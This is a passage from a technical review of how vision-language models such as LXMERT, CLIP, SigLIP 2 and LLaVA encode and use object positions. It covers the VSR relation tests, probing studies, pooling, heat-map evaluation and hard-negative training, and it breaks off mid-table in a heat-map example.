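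Rajabi and Košecká arrived at the nine relations by merging many of VSR's original ones and dropping others, such as "behind" and "facing". For example, "on" and "over" became "above", while "touching", "beside" and nine others became "near". This suits a system that works with flat boxes, and they note that harder relations would need information about depth. They had 3,895 items left and used 3,116 for training and 779 for testing.

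Ranking has an advantage over a yes/no question. One of their examples is a photograph captioned "The bed is next to the bicycle", in which the bed is also behind, to the left of, near and touching the bicycle. A system that ranks "left of" first has chosen a true relation, and it can still get credit if "next to" is among its top three.

The system ranked the caption's relation first for 41.97% of the test items using only the box coordinates. Re-ranking raised this to 53.78%. Adding the direction and distance between the box centres raised it only to 54.04%, which makes sense because the network could already calculate both from the coordinates. The highest top-three accuracy was 88.96%, without the added direction and distance.

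So the boxes contain useful information about relations, but it is harder to tell how useful, because the study compares the scores with random guessing among nine relations, which gives 11.11% for the top choice and 33.33% for the top three. The nine are unlikely to be equally common, since "near" combines eleven VSR relations, including "touching", the most frequent. A system that always ranked the three most common relations first, without using the photograph, would probably score well above 33% on the top-three measure.

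Rajabi and Košecká then compare their system with models that answered yes/no questions about the same test items. The best of these, MDETR, scored 95.63%. It learns to draw boxes for phrases and was further trained on GQA, a large set of questions about images. They argue that their system did better relative to chance, since its top-three score is 55.63 points above chance and MDETR's yes/no score is 45.63 points above.

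This comparison is weak evidence because the two tests have different maximum margins above chance. A perfect model would score 100% on the yes/no test, only 50 points above chance, and that margin would still be smaller than the one on the other test. The table corrects for guessing by dividing each margin by that test's maximum.

| Test | Score | Chance | Margin | Largest possible margin | Corrected score |
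|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine relations, first choice | 54.04 | 11.11 | 42.93 | 88.89 | 48% |
| Nine relations, top three | 88.96 | 33.33 | 55.63 | 66.67 | 83% |
| MDETR, yes/no | 95.63 | 50.00 | 45.63 | 50.00 | 91% |

The order is now reversed, with MDETR ahead. The systems' training also differed, since the small network trained on VSR items with the same nine relations and MDETR did not train on VSR.

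But MDETR's 95.63% is a doubtful measure of spatial understanding. On the full set of VSR relations, MDETR scored only 53.35% on the zero-shot split and 54.54% on the random split. A version of LXMERT trained on GQA shows a similar jump, from 55.23% on the random split to 95.37% on the nine-relation test. Rajabi and Košecká suggest that GQA's questions resemble the merged relations.

A tendency to answer "yes" would explain the jump more simply. A ranking test needs captions whose relation is correct, so the 779 items are presumably all true, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. If LXMERT also accepts 95% of the true captions in the full random test, and half of that test's captions are true, then its 55% overall score means it rejects only about 15% of the false ones. If so, neither score is much evidence of whether locating the objects first works better.

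When Rajabi and Košecká turned the full VSR test into yes/no questions, GPV-1 answered 52.25% correctly on the zero-shot split and 54.69% on the random split, both close to chance. It answered 58.27% correctly on the nine-relation items. Yet a tiny network using GPV-1's boxes for those items picked the caption's relation out of nine in 42% of cases, without re-ranking. The network had the advantage of training on VSR, and the two results may come from differently trained versions of GPV-1. Still, they suggest that a model can return informative locations and fail to use them when it answers, which is the reverse of LXMERT's supposed problem.

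We don't know how accurate those locations were. VSR has no boxes, so Rajabi and Košecká used GPV-1's own relevance scores as a substitute for correct labels, noting that most fell between 0.8 and 1.0. A high score means that GPV-1 was confident in a box, but the box may still be wrong. Still, a user can look at the two boxes and see whether a wrong relation came from a wrong location, which is not possible with LXMERT's single score.

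The design also lets researchers replace GPV-1 with a better detector. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) found that specialised vision models drew much better boxes than general-purpose ones. LISA-7B, a specialised model, had a mean IoU of 0.649, compared with 0.181 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper recommends the opposite order, in which a general model first works out which object a request refers to and a detector then draws the box. The best general models of 2026 draw far better boxes than GPT-4o did, so the case for a separate detector is now weaker.

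## LXMERT and captions with swapped position words

CLIP's ordinary match score doesn't reflect much of the left/right information in its image patches. In *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models*, Philipp Rösch and Jindřich Libovický tested whether LXMERT has a similar problem. They replaced one position word in each caption with its opposite, so that a computer screen "in the background" became one "in the foreground". LXMERT classified more than 98% of the altered captions as matches. Yet small classifiers trained on its internal vectors identified the relative positions of image regions with an average accuracy of 89%.

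### Changing one position word

LXMERT combines each region's appearance numbers, f, and box coordinates, p, into one vector, v, of 768 numbers:

f̂ = LN(W_F f + b_F)

p̂ = LN(W_P p + b_P)

v = (f̂ + p̂) / 2

The W and b terms are learned. LN is layer normalisation, which puts the numbers in both vectors on a similar scale so that the 2,048 appearance numbers don't outweigh the four coordinates. A weak position signal in the input is therefore unlikely to explain any failure by LXMERT to use position.

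Rösch and Libovický trained four versions of LXMERT with different position information: none, the centre of each box, the full box, or the full box plus an estimate of the object's depth. LXMERT's matching accuracy was 91% on validation data with equal numbers of true and false captions.

The harder test used validation captions that contained a position word with a clear opposite: left/right, above/below, under/over, foreground/background or before/behind. It either replaced the whole caption with a random one from another image or swapped only the position word. The version with full boxes rejected 96.8% of the random captions but only 1.7% of the swapped ones. The other versions did about the same.

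These figures are recall, the share of mismatched captions that the model rejects. Every pair in both tests is a mismatch, so the tests don't measure how often LXMERT wrongly rejects a true caption, and a model that rejected everything would score 100%. A recall of 1.7% means that LXMERT accepted nearly every swapped caption, whereas guessing would score 50%.

The swap may still have lowered LXMERT's match probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90, for example, would leave the caption accepted. Comparing the scores of the original and altered captions would have shown this. The word search wrongly selected some captions, such as "Surfers waiting for the right wave to ride", but a few bad items cannot explain a failure rate above 98%.

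### What the probes could read

To test whether LXMERT's region vectors contain position information, Rösch and Libovický froze the model and trained probes on those vectors. The probes predicted the answers to nine yes/no questions about every ordered pair of regions, or 9 × 36 × 36 = 11,664 answers per image. Average accuracy was 88.7% for the LXMERT version with full boxes and 80.0% for the version with no position input. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each question.

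| Question about two regions | No positions | Full boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first one's centre further left? | 65.0 | 94.3 |
| Is its centre lower? | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Is it entirely to the left? | 82.1 | 96.8 |
| Is it entirely below? | 89.9 | 97.0 |
| Is it inside the other box? | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Are the boxes free of overlap? | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| Is its median depth nearer? | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| Is it within the middle half of the other's depth range? | 75.3 | 75.8 |
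| Is it significantly nearer? | 78.4 | 84.6 |

The version without coordinates could do so well partly because an object's type predicts its position. Sky is usually at the top of a picture and shoes at the bottom. Object type helps much more with vertical order than with horizontal order, where accuracy was only 65.0%.

The 80% average also looks better than it is, because chance is above 50% for some questions. When the question is whether one box is inside another, "no" is correct for at least half of the ordered pairs, and probably for many more, because two boxes cannot each be inside the other. Chance is close to 50% for the question about which centre is further left, and there the coordinates added 29 points.

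LXMERT's vectors barely helped the probes predict whether two boxes overlap, although the full boxes determine the answer. The probes could therefore recover a rough layout from the vectors but not the exact edges of objects.

The matching classifier may not have had access to even the rough layout, because it reads the summary vector, while the probes read the vectors of the 36 regions. Position information may never have reached the summary vector, or the classifier may not have used it. The probes also test whether one region is to the left of another, not which region shows the "computer screen". LXMERT could therefore encode the arrangement of its regions without connecting the caption's nouns to them.

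Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, separated the first two possibilities in ten models that encode image and text separately, as CLIP does. In simple photographs of two objects, probes read left/right order from the image's summary vector with 77 to 99% accuracy, but the match score did not use this information and stayed at chance. In artificial scenes where two objects traded places, the summary vectors of nine of the ten models no longer contained which object was on which side, though the vectors for small image patches still did.

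A text encoder can also lose the information in a caption's position word. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) could identify the relation almost perfectly from the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produced for the relation word itself. But a probe on the vector for the whole caption tracked a changed relation only 7 percentage points better than chance.

LXMERT's failure also suggests that explicit position encoding would not by itself have cured VisualBERT's low score on VSR.

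### Easy negatives don't require position

A negative is a false caption used in training. LXMERT's original negatives come from other images and are easy. A hard negative differs from a true caption in one detail.

During training, LXMERT might receive the photograph of a student at her desk, with a computer screen glowing in the background, paired with its own caption or with one about a man eating a light meal in a travel trailer. It can reject the second caption because the photograph shows no man, meal or trailer. Changing "background" to "foreground" in the student's caption would create a mismatch that could help teach the model about position, but LXMERT's training almost never includes such a pair. The classifier can ignore the word without making more errors, so training does little to connect it to the regions' positions.

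Position words such as "left" and "right" are also uncommon in the training captions, appearing in 2.9% of those from COCO and 3.4% of those from Visual Genome. Adding more such captions would not remove the underlying problem, because the negatives would still be easy. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) makes the same argument about CLIP's contrastive training.

### Training LXMERT on swapped captions

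Rösch and Libovický then made answering the nine position questions part of LXMERT's own training. They also swapped the position word in half of the captions that had one and trained the matching classifier to reject the altered captions. The table shows recall in per cent before and after these two changes.

| Position input | Random captions, before | Swapped word, before | Random captions, after | Swapped word, after |
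|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.4 | 96.8 | 78.1 |
| Centres | 96.5 | 0.3 | 97.7 | 79.5 |
| Full boxes | 96.8 | 1.7 | 97.7 | 79.3 |
| Boxes and depth | 97.1 | 1.2 | 97.1 | 79.5 |

The coordinates can't be responsible for most of the rise from under 2% to nearly 80%, because the version that received no positions improved almost as much as the others.

A text shortcut could produce similar numbers. Suppose that 80 of 100 captions say "background" and 20 say "foreground". Swapping the word in half of each group leaves 40 true and 10 false "background" captions, and 10 true and 40 false "foreground" captions. A model that rejects every "foreground" caption then rejects 40 of the 50 false captions, or 80%, without using the image. It also wrongly rejects 10 of the 50 true captions, but recall on the false captions doesn't measure that error.

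The counts are invented, and the improvement may be genuine. After the new training, the version without coordinates could tell which of two regions was further left 88.1% of the time, up from 65.0%. Object type can hardly explain that, so the appearance numbers must contain other clues to horizontal position, which the matching classifier could have used. Measuring recall for each pair of swapped words would help show whether the improvement is genuine. "Left" and "right" are probably about equally common, so a classifier that only rejected the rarer word would catch about half of the swaps between them.

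The new training had almost no effect on question answering. On GQA's 12,578 test questions, the version with full boxes scored 59.0% before and 58.7% after, a difference of about 38 questions. Its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.6% on questions with horizontal position words and fell from 49.4% to 48.3% on those with depth words.

One reason may be that GQA depends little on position input. Without coordinates, the original LXMERT scored 58.1%, less than a point below the version with full boxes. Rösch and Libovický also point to the small number of training captions with position words and to the detector, which sometimes misses the object a question is about. It remains unclear whether LXMERT learned to use positions but GQA scores don't reflect this, or whether it learned something that works only on swapped captions.

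### Hard negatives and text shortcuts

Larger sets of hard negatives have somewhat improved LXMERT's results on GQA. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2026; work from 2023) trained LXMERT's matching classifier on 16.4 million captions generated from image annotations. The false captions changed one detail, usually to something else in the same picture. LXMERT's accuracy on a human-written test rose from 49.0% to 66.2%, and its GQA accuracy after further training rose from 53.5% to 55.5%. The GQA gain may have had little to do with location, since the captions also covered colours, counts and objects.

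LXMERT's score on spatial relations improved much less on an outside test, *VALSE* (2021), rising from 50.0% to 51.6% on captions in which only the preposition is wrong. The wrong prepositions often sound odd, which makes the test a poor measure of vision for some models. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) gave both captions to LLaMA, a language model, without the image. By choosing the likelier wording, LLaMA picked the correct caption 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.3% for CLIP with the image.

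Models can also learn the same cue during training. When Dönmez and colleagues trained BERT to spot their false captions from the text alone, it reached about 66% under loose rules for choosing the wrong detail and about 58% under strict ones. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) tries to reduce this bias by scoring candidate captions with two language models from different families. Udandarao and colleagues warn against filtering with a single model, because other models can still find differences it missed.

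Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* that if every altered caption in training is false, even a plausible one, models are rewarded for detecting that a caption has been altered, whether or not its meaning has changed. They tested CLIP models with a second true caption as well as a false one. For "cutting board next to pan", the false caption used "far from" and the second true one used "near". DAC-LLM, a model trained on hard negatives, preferred the original to the false caption 87.6% of the time, but it ranked both true captions above the false one only 48.9% of the time, hardly better than ordinary CLIP's 46.8%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also reports substantial drops for models trained on hard negatives when a test adds a second true caption.

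Hard negatives do not always help models with separate encoders use the left/right information they have. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fine-tuned a CLIP model on 256,000 pairs using three methods, one of which placed captions with left and right swapped in the same training batch. Accuracy on left and right stayed between 48.5% and 51.5%. But *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports that small models learned the relation from artificial scenes and reached 98% on new pairs of objects, so such training can work in principle, at least when the scenes are very simple.

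Results for generative models depend heavily on the model. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three of them on questions with closely related wrong answers, then repeated the tests with a plain grey image in place of each photograph. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on spatial questions rose from 41.2% to 47.3% with the photograph and from 32.4% to 48.0% with the grey image, so after training the photograph no longer helped. For LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, the accuracy gained from seeing the photograph grew from 9.5 percentage points to between 14 and 18.

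LLaVA-NeXT also improved from 62.8% to 85.9% on spatial questions from a separate benchmark, while its accuracy with a grey image stayed near chance. When Chodavarapu trained it only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on above/below questions still rose from 65.4% to 78.8%. This is good evidence that it learned to use the layout of the image and not just particular words, although it didn't have to locate the objects in the test. On VSR's true/false captions, however, its largest gain was only from 61.7% to 64.8%, and the other two models did not improve.

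## CLIP: matching from one vector for the whole image

Unlike LXMERT, CLIP reduces the photograph to a single vector without using the caption, so position information missing from that vector cannot affect the match. The vectors CLIP builds it from may still contain that information. Researchers have looked for object locations in both the single vector and the vectors behind it, and their results depend heavily on the method they used.

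### From patches to a score

A common version of CLIP scores a photograph against a caption in four steps:

1. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position.
2. Attention layers pass information between the patches and a class token, an extra vector that corresponds to no patch.
3. Pooling reduces everything to one vector. CLIP keeps the class token from the last layer and drops the patch vectors. Other models average the patch vectors, or take the largest value that each number reaches in any patch.
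4. The cosine similarity between this vector and the caption's vector gives the score.

Training adjusts both encoders to reduce a contrastive loss. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, write the loss for a batch of N pairs as

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ)] − (1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(yᵢ·xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(yᵢ·xⱼ/τ)]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the pooled vectors of image i and its caption, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The first half of the loss is small when each image scores highest with its own caption, and the second half is small when each caption scores highest with its own image.

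Suppose a photograph of a cat behind a laptop has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with captions about a bus and a beach. With τ = 0.05, the fraction in the first half is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 2e²) = 0.96, and this photograph's term is −log 0.96 = 0.04, so it barely changes the model during training. If "The laptop is behind the cat" replaced the bus caption and also scored 0.30, the term would rise to 0.70. Wrong captions this close to the right one are rare in CLIP's batches, so most of its negatives are as easy as LXMERT's.

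The loss contains only pooled vectors. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a study of an encoder trained without negatives, points out that this places no constraint on the patch vectors. CLIP's last-layer patch vectors don't contribute to the score, so nothing in training requires the vector for a patch of fur to resemble the vector for the word "cat".

### What pooling can lose

Average pooling is the simplest example. An encoder might describe each patch with three numbers, for cat, laptop and desk. A picture with one cat patch (1, 0, 0), one laptop patch (0, 1, 0) and two desk patches (0, 0, 1) would then have the average (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The average stays the same if the cat and the laptop trade places, so it shows how much of each object the picture contains but not where the objects are.

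Adding a fourth number for each patch's horizontal position doesn't help, because the average position is also the same in both pictures. The encoder would need a number that combines an object with its position, such as "cat on the left". For "behind", it would need to compare the two objects first, since no single patch shows which is further away.

CLIP's attention layers could compute such combinations and pass them to the class token, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's probes suggest that they do so to some extent.

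Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, measured how much information pooling can hide. They used an unchanged version of SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP. Each test image had a small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes, and a small classifier had to name the target's colour and shape. In a second version of the image, the target swapped its colour or shape with another object, so the overall mix of colours and shapes stayed the same. The classifier had to get both versions right.

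Accuracy was 3.2% with SigLIP's own pooled vector and 3.5% with an average of the patch vectors, where chance was 2.8%. A classifier that learned which patches to weight most before pooling reached 93.5%, so the patch vectors contained nearly all the information the task required.

The effect was smaller in photographs. When the classifier had to name the colours of two objects of the same type, such as the upper and the lower animal, it got both right about 4% of the time with pooled vectors and 17% of the time when the question guided the choice of patches. With patches from the correct box it reached only 33%, partly because the colour labels are noisy.

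Small targets are hard for pooling because a change that affects M of N patches moves the average by only M/N of the change in those patches. This dilution would be much weaker for VSR's large objects, but the effects of a swap can still cancel out in the average, as they do with the cat and the laptop.

### Naming every patch

Ranasinghe and colleagues tested whether CLIP's patch vectors can be used to locate objects. From a list of object names, they gave each image position the name whose text vector best matched the patch vector there. They scored the named regions against outlines drawn by people, using mean IoU, which applies the overlap measure for boxes to regions of any shape.

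OpenAI's CLIP scored 16.4% on PASCAL VOC (which has 20 object types), 8.7% on COCO, and 5.8% on ADE20K (which has many background categories). In a photograph of a bird, "bird" was the best match at every position, including the background. Ranasinghe and colleagues conclude that such models profoundly lack an understanding of object location.

They then built a variant called CLIPpy with two main changes. The first was maximum pooling. Each number in the pooled vector now comes from a single position, so training adjusts that position alone. They suggest that the easiest way to match many pictures of birds with "bird" is then to use the positions where the birds are. The second was to start from pre-trained encoders. The image encoder came from DINO, a method that trains on pictures without labels, and the text encoder was Sentence-T5.

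CLIPpy scored 50.8% on VOC, while an ordinary CLIP trained on the same 12 million pairs scored 17.5%. CLIPpy also scored higher on COCO (23.8% compared with 7.8%) and ADE20K (13.1% compared with 5.0%). The two models were about equally accurate at choosing the right label for ImageNet photographs, at 45.3% for CLIPpy and 46.0% for CLIP.

Another experiment kept the pre-trained encoders and varied only the pooling. The last column of the table shows how well clusters of similar patch vectors fit the outlined objects, regardless of names. All figures are percentages.

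| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC, named regions | VOC, regions without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| Average | 44.0 | 11.6 | 38.1 |
| Class token | 46.0 | 4.0 | 40.4 |

The model with the best matching accuracy was the worst at naming regions, so a matching score can be almost useless for judging localisation. Starting from an image encoder pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, instead of one pre-trained with DINO, also raised ImageNet accuracy (from 42.3% to 53.3%) but cut the VOC score (from 50.8% to 22.5%).

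The last column also weakens the claim that CLIP lacks location information. With a class token, the regions formed by the patches still scored 40.4% for how well they fitted the objects, not far below CLIPpy's 47.5%, so most of the drop to 4.0% must come from naming the regions. The patch vectors separate the bird from the sky fairly well, but comparing them with text vectors doesn't show this because training never aligned the two.

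Ranasinghe and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, to test whether backgrounds mislead the models. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, at telling waterbirds from landbirds.

| Model and bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, waterbirds | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| CLIP, landbirds | 38.8 | 71.7 |
| CLIPpy, waterbirds | 76.9 | 74.9 |
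| CLIPpy, landbirds | 80.0 | 84.1 |

CLIP lost over 30 points when the background didn't suit the bird, while CLIPpy lost 2 to 4. This is good evidence that CLIP used the background as a shortcut, because only the background changed. It is weaker evidence that better localisation removed the shortcut, because CLIPpy differs from CLIP in both pooling and pre-training, and either could have made it less sensitive to backgrounds in some other way.

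### Maps that favour the background

Comparing patches with a caption also gives a heat map, but CLIP's maps tend to be brighter on the background than on the named object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, subtracted the average score on the background from the average score on the object. On a scale from −100 to 100, the difference was negative for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets, ranging from about −10 to −28.

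Li and colleagues traced the reversal to CLIP's attention layers, which link patches that show different things. An earlier paper, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), had attributed it to the pooling step. They also found that the map for an empty caption looks much like the map for a real label, which means much of a map is unrelated to the labelled object.

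CLIP Surgery improves CLIP's map of where objects are without any training. It adds a second path through the network that reuses CLIP's weights but makes each patch draw mainly on similar patches. On one dataset, this changed the difference between object and background from −17 to +31 and raised the map's mean IoU from 15.8% to 43.5%. The original path still produced CLIP's answers about what was in the pictures, so their accuracy stayed at 47.09%, which shows that the same model can give the same answers whether its map is bad or good.

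The better map shows that CLIP's weights can be used to locate the object fairly accurately. It doesn't show what CLIP relied on either, because it comes from a path that CLIP doesn't use to produce its answer.

Some background patches are bright for another reason. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of the patch vectors in DINOv2, Meta's successor to DINO, are roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appear mostly in plain areas such as an empty wall. A classifier predicting a patch's position from its vector was right 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches but only 22.8% for outliers. However, a classifier naming the model of an aircraft in the picture from a single patch vector was right 79.1% of the time with an outlier, compared with 17.1% with an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues infer that the encoder reuses uninformative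 patches to store information about the whole image.

They ran these probes only on DINOv2, but found similar outliers in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Adding a few spare tokens during training, which they call registers, removed the outliers from the image patches in both models. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy was about the same, at 59.9% without registers and 60.1% with them. Registers didn't improve a method that finds objects from OpenCLIP's patches, so outliers are only part of the problem with CLIP's maps. What the outliers store is still being studied. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates them more with structure and texture, and registers more with high-level concepts.

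*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of units in OpenCLIP determine where the outliers form, and used those units to shift the outliers into an extra token outside the image. The class token's attention map then fitted the objects better, with mean IoU rising from 34.7% to 40.0%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Switching the units off instead reduced accuracy by about 20%. OpenCLIP's accuracy therefore depends on the outliers, but not on their position.

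Words written in a photograph can trick CLIP into naming the wrong object. Jiang and colleagues also moved outliers onto such words, which reduced the trick's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the words did. An outlier therefore hides the content of its own patch, even though it attracts a lot of attention.

A map for "cat" that highlights a bare patch of wall therefore can't prove that CLIP failed to detect the cat. CLIP may have relied on the room, much as it relied on the water when classifying birds, but the wall's vector may also contain information about the cat. LXMERT's relevancy maps have the same problem. The Waterbirds test is more informative because it changes the background and measures the effect on the answer.

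### Adding entity locations to CLIP's score

If missing locations cause bad matches, supplying them should help. *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities* (Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká, 2025) tries this without any training.

For a caption such as "A man is holding a sign", a separate detector called Grounding DINO finds the man and the sign. The method blacks out everything except the man and encodes the result with CLIP, then does the same for the sign and for the two together. It adds these vectors to the vector e for the whole image:

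e′ = e + s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃

The three added vectors represent the subject, the object and the relation, and each weight s is the cosine similarity between its vector and the corresponding words. CLIP then compares e′ with the full caption.

Each test item has one caption, one correct image and one image that differs in subject, relation or object, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

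| Test and changed part | CLIP | CLIP with located entities |
|---|---|---|
| ComVG, subject | 88.61 | 92.38 |
| ComVG, relation | 68.52 | 69.45 |
| ComVG, object | 93.85 | 94.27 |
| ComVG, all | 86.38 | 87.85 |
| SVO-Probes, subject | 87.46 | 89.54 |
| SVO-Probes, relation | 82.31 | 83.27 |
| SVO-Probes, object | 90.27 | 91.75 |
| SVO-Probes, all | 84.79 | 86.29 |

The gain was about 1.5 points on both tests. It was largest for changed subjects and under one point for relations, where CLIP was least accurate. With BLIP-2, a stronger model, the method lowered accuracy on ComVG's relations from 83.52% to 82.73%.

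Vongala and colleagues also used the method to re-rank the ten images that CLIP ranked closest to a caption. This increased how often the correct image came first from 54.4% to 66.5% on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, but only from 19.4% to 20.4% on COCO. CLIP searched a larger pool of images on COCO, so the correct image was probably missing from the top ten more often, and re-ranking can't add it.

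These results suggest that isolating the entities helps CLIP check whether they are present. They are weaker evidence about whether locations help with relations, because the method uses the boxes to select pixels and never compares their coordinates. It would produce the same boxes, weights and image vector for "The cat is behind the laptop" and "The laptop is behind the cat". Many of the relations here are also actions, such as holding or swinging, which depend on more than position. The small network that Rajabi and Košecká trained on box coordinates was a more direct test of whether locations help.

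### Encoders trained to localise

Newer encoders learn about location during training. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) keeps SigLIP's matching task, in which the model classifies every image-caption pairing in a batch as right or wrong. It adds a temporary text decoder that reads the patch vectors before pooling and learns to caption the image, give the box for a phrase and describe the contents of a box. Late in training, two more tasks improve the patch vectors directly. In one, the encoder predicts the vectors of hidden patches.

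To measure localisation, Tschannen and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a new decoder on its patches to draw a box around a described object. On RefCOCO, a standard localisation test, 86.0% of the boxes for SigLIP 2 had an IoU of at least 0.5, compared with 67.3% for SigLIP and 65.2% for CLIP. Matching improved much less, with SigLIP 2 ranking the correct image first for 54.7% of COCO captions and SigLIP for 51.2%.

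A decoder that has access to the image only through CLIP's patch vectors can box most described objects (65.2%), even though CLIP's own heat maps favour the background. *Sophon* (2026) similarly reports that simple probes read spatial direction from SigLIP and DINOv2 with about 85% accuracy, matching CLIP. DINOv2 learned without captions, so this information doesn't depend on training with text. The probes did best on the middle layers, and a heat map made from the last layer may not reflect what those layers encode.

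SigLIP 2 still matches captions through one pooled vector. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better patch features had fixed caption matching. The test used pairs of computer-drawn scenes whose captions combine the same words differently, such as "a red sphere and a blue cylinder" and "a blue sphere and a red cylinder". A model passes only if it matches both images and both captions correctly, which random scores would achieve one time in six. The alternative to pooled matching splits the caption into phrases such as "red sphere", finds the crop of the image that best fits each phrase, and averages the similarities. The table gives the percentage of passes.

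| Model | Pooled vectors | Phrases and crops |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5 | 44.7 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 47.6 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 56.4 |

With pooled vectors, even the newer encoders do worse than random scoring. This can happen if a model scores one image slightly higher than the other with both captions. The encoders evidently detect the colours, since matching phrases with crops raised the base SigLIP 2's score on swapped colours from 3.7% to 94.9%. The same method reached only 7.1% on swapped sizes, perhaps because a crop of one object doesn't show how large it is compared with another. Such a crop also wouldn't show whether the object is behind another.

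Miranda and colleagues also trained a small network to match captions to images using either frozen pooled vectors or frozen patch and word vectors. For Perception Encoder, a recent model from Meta, the pass rate was 1.9% with pooled vectors and 30.0% with patch and word vectors. Fine-tuning the whole encoder but still matching with pooled vectors gave 8.3%.

Generative models avoid this bottleneck because their language model receives the patch vectors. SigLIP 2 remains a strong image encoder for them, and its variants take the top nine places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). But a generative model's answers can still improve without its localisation improving. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), replacing a small SigLIP encoder with one over four times larger raised a model's average score on questions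 from 69.2% to 72.7%, while its localisation score fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. Keeping the small encoder but increasing the image width from 224 to 384 pixels raised both scores, to 72.4% and 53.9%.

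## Comparing heat maps with object boxes in BLIP, CLIP and ALBEF

Rajabi and Košecká showed only four relevancy maps for LXMERT, too few to measure how often such maps miss the named object. In *Q-GroundCAM*, they compared heat maps from four models with annotated boxes, using up to 14,481 phrases per test. The hottest point was often on the correct object even when much of the heat was elsewhere. However, they did not record whether the models matched the captions correctly. Later work also shows that a map's score can depend more on the method used to make the map than on the model.

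### From a matching score to a heat map

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for image classifiers, estimates which parts of an image raised a chosen score. A layer of a classifier contains many channels, and each channel k is a grid of activations Aᵏ laid out like the image. Grad-CAM first works out how much each channel matters to the score y, by averaging the gradient over the grid's Z positions:

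αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the channels, weighted by their importance, and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because regions with those values probably belong to other objects. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the named object. The maps are coarse, at 14 × 14 cells for the networks they used, and have to be enlarged to fit the image.

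For a caption, y is the matching score. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, which encodes the image and the text separately and then combines them in a third encoder. As in LXMERT, a classifier uses a summary vector to decide whether the two match. Grad-CAM can use the attention between words and image patches in place of the channels, so each word gets its own map. BLIP, a later model, also has this kind of matching classifier.

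### What the pointing game misses

The pointing game is the usual way to score a heat map. A map counts as a hit if its hottest point is inside the correct box, and accuracy is the fraction of maps that are hits.

*Q-GroundCAM* identifies two problems with the pointing game. Several points may tie for hottest, some inside the box and some outside, so the result depends on which one the program picks. The game also counts a heat map as correct whenever the hottest point is inside the box, however much heat lies outside it.

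Rajabi and Košecká therefore add three measures. A is the heat at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Soft IoU extends the usual overlap score to maps with intermediate values. They take it from work on image segmentation, where the standard formula is

soft IoU = ΣAM / (ΣA + ΣM − ΣAM)

The inside/outside ratio compares the total heat inside the box, S_in, with the total outside, S_out:

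ratio = σ(log(S_in / S_out))

The weighted distance penalty also takes account of D, the distance from each outside pixel to the box:

penalty = σ(log(ΣA(1 − M)D / ΣA))

The last two formulas simplify because σ(log x) equals x / (1 + x). The ratio becomes S_in / (S_in + S_out), the share of the heat inside the box. The penalty becomes d / (1 + d), where d is the average distance of the heat from the box, with heat inside the box counted as distance zero.

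Suppose the grid below is a heat map for "cat", and the correct box covers the four cells in rows 1 and 2 of columns 1 and 2. A laptop fills the four cells at the bottom right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
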